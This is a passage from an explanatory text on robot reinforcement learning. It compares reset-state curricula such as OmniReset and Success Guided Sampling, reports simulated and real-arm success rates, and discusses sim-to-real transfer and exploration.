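In manipulation, the goal itself can supply those easy starts. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called OmniReset around this idea. The user names the object to move, its goal position and the area where the robot works. The program then generates four kinds of starting state:

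- **Reaching:** the object lies somewhere on the table and the gripper is somewhere else.
- **Near the object:** the gripper is close to one of 1,000 computed grasp positions, either open or closed.
- **Stable grasp:** the gripper already holds the object in the air.
- **Near the goal:** the object is at the goal or slightly displaced from it, with the gripper touching it. To find these positions, the program puts the object at the goal and dislodges it with small random forces.

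The program discards physically impossible states and samples the rest uniformly, without ordering them or prescribing a route between them. Even so, the policies learned to finish the task first from states near the goal and then from states progressively farther away. In the drawer task, the policy learned to flip the drawer over and push it into the cabinet instead of grasping it, although a quarter of the starting states had the drawer already in the gripper.

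The reward was 1 for success, plus much smaller amounts for bringing the gripper closer to the object and the object closer to its goal, so it was not completely sparse. In simulation, the policies succeeded in 95% of attempts at inserting a peg, 94% at screwing in a table leg and 90% at inserting a drawer, always starting from reaching states. Three other methods each used 100 demonstrations but still did badly when the object could start anywhere on the table. Their policies could often finish from near the goal but couldn't do the whole task.

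### Success Guided Sampling with a million simulators

*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) found that uniform sampling of such states stops working well on harder tasks. Success Guided Sampling, the method it introduced in October 2026, records the last 100 outcomes from each of 32,768 starting configurations in an assembly task. If p is the share of successes, the configuration's weight is

w = (p + ε)^(κt) × (1 − p + ε)^(κ(1 − t))

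Here t is the success rate to favour, and κ sets how strongly to favour it. The small constant ε keeps every configuration in use, so the program can detect when one that always failed starts to succeed. For assembly, t is 0.5 and κ is 1, which makes w roughly the square root of p(1 − p). The sampler then flattens the weights further. With these settings, a configuration that succeeds half the time gets about seven times as many episodes as one that always fails.

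The reward for assembly depended only on success, apart from small penalties for rough or unsafe movement, so assembly is a better test of sparse reward than OmniReset. The hardest task was to pick up a nut, orient it and screw it onto a bolt through six and a half turns. In a separate test, one policy learned to move a four-legged robot across 13 kinds of terrain, including stepping stones and floating islands. The table gives average success in simulation over three training runs, with about a million simulators in parallel.

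| Task | Success Guided Sampling | Prioritized Level Replay | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut and bolt, Franka arm | 70% | 5% | 6% |
| Crossing terrain | 73% | 54% | – |

Increasing scale alone barely helped with the nut-and-bolt task, just as parallel simulation barely helps with a long combination lock. It also took a lot of compute. Each run occupied at least 64 graphics processors for more than five days, because each processor could run no more than 16,384 simulators.

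The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On a UR5e arm, whose controller lets the policy command the gripper's movement directly, the method completed the nut-and-bolt task in 90% of attempts, compared with 49% for uniform sampling and 60% for Prioritized Level Replay. On five simpler assembly tasks, it did about as well as uniform sampling. For inserting a rod, all three methods reached about 98% with 262,144 simulators, but with 32,768 only Success Guided Sampling succeeded at all. The method also beat Sampling for Learnability at crossing terrain, though that comparison used at most 32,768 simulators.

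Choosing well among starting states couldn't make up for missing the easy ones near the goal. Removing those states from the rod task reduced success to zero, even when the robot started with the rod beside its grippers or above the hole.

Neither of these robot projects tested an exploration bonus. Yin and colleagues describe bonuses as complementary to their approach but difficult to scale in practice. The two projects show that well-chosen starts can make a bonus unnecessary on these tasks, but not how well a bonus with well-chosen features, like the one used to teach a robot to open doors, would have worked.

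### From simulated assembly to real assembly

Both projects trained a second policy to imitate the first from camera images, and ran it on a real arm without fine-tuning.

| Task | Method | First policy, simulated | Camera policy, simulated | Camera policy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh a gear | Success Guided Sampling | 96% | 96% | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Insert a rod | Success Guided Sampling | 96% | 93% | 30 of 49 (61%) |
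| Nut and bolt | Success Guided Sampling | 90% | 89% | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Insert a peg | OmniReset | 95% | 55% | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| Screw in a table leg | OmniReset | 94% | 44% | 31 of 55 (56%) |
| Insert a drawer | OmniReset | 90% | 84% | 8 of 52 (15%) |

A real trial counted as a failure only if a person had to step in, so the robot had time to keep trying. This may explain why the peg policy did better in reality than in simulation. That policy succeeded on the first try in only 22% of real trials, and the nut-and-bolt policy in 12.5%.

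Both projects used domain randomisation, but the large drops for the nut and the drawer suggest that some errors in the simulated contact remained. Policies that grasped a part cleanly and inserted it directly transferred better than those that relied on fine details of contact. For example, some simulated policies reoriented a peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it, which often failed on the real arm.

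Making the simulator more accurate could stop the policies from learning at all. OmniReset gave the gripper pads a friction coefficient of 100, so an object stayed fixed between them even in an implausible grasp. *A Balanced Data Diet* tried values from 0.5 to 2, and only 2 allowed stable training. OmniReset's policies also explored poorly with realistic friction in the arm's joints. Yin and colleagues therefore trained each policy without joint friction first, then gradually raised the friction once the policy was succeeding. This is good evidence for the conflict between accuracy and exploration that Morgenstein and colleagues described.

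### Someone has to know where the goal is

OmniReset can generate useful starting states because the engineer knows what a finished assembly looks like. It handles one rigid object at a time, and its program for computing grasps can fail on objects with complicated hollow shapes. Multi-fingered hands, or two arms working together, would make stable grasps harder to compute in advance. Success Guided Sampling relies on the same kind of starting states but doesn't generate them.

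In *Pitfall!*, or in a building where nobody knows what is behind the doors, there may be no known goal state to work back from, so an agent has to search forwards. Go-Explore does this without an exploration bonus, but it needs a sensible way to group states into cells, and it works best if it can restore saved states.

A physical robot can't restore an earlier state, so if it drops a nut on the floor during fine-tuning, a person has to pick it up. Varied starting states in simulation can still help, because a policy trained from thousands of awkward positions is more likely to recover from a mistake. In simulation, forces that pushed the robot off course barely affected OmniReset's policies, while the success rates of competing methods dropped quickly. On the real arm, OmniReset's policies often recovered from a failed grasp and tried again.

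### Starting beside the right cabinet

Recovering from a failed grasp is different from searching for a hidden object. OmniReset's first policy receives the position of every object, so it never has to search for one.

A chosen starting state can remove the need to search. Suppose a kitchen robot has to find a pot that is in a different cabinet in each episode. If training starts with the robot's hand on the right cabinet, the robot quickly learns to open a door and lift out a pot, but it learns nothing about where to look because the starting position reveals the pot's location. Restoring a state from the middle of a search doesn't solve this unless the simulator also restores the policy's memory of which cabinets it has checked. The robot still needs episodes that start at the kitchen door, with the pot's location hidden.

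A curriculum can make such training more effective. Rutherford and colleagues found that Sampling for Learnability beat both domain randomisation and Prioritized Level Replay on a meta-reinforcement learning benchmark of small grid worlds, where the rules change from task to task. The method would help less with a policy that had learned to stand still because searching lowered its reward, like those in Norman and Clune's maze. Such a policy's success rate p is zero in every maze, so p(1 − p) is also zero and can't be used to choose a better maze to practise on.

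Bronars and colleagues started their peg policy close to the hole, which made a first success easier to reach. The starting position didn't reveal the hole's direction, so the policy still had to learn to search by touch.
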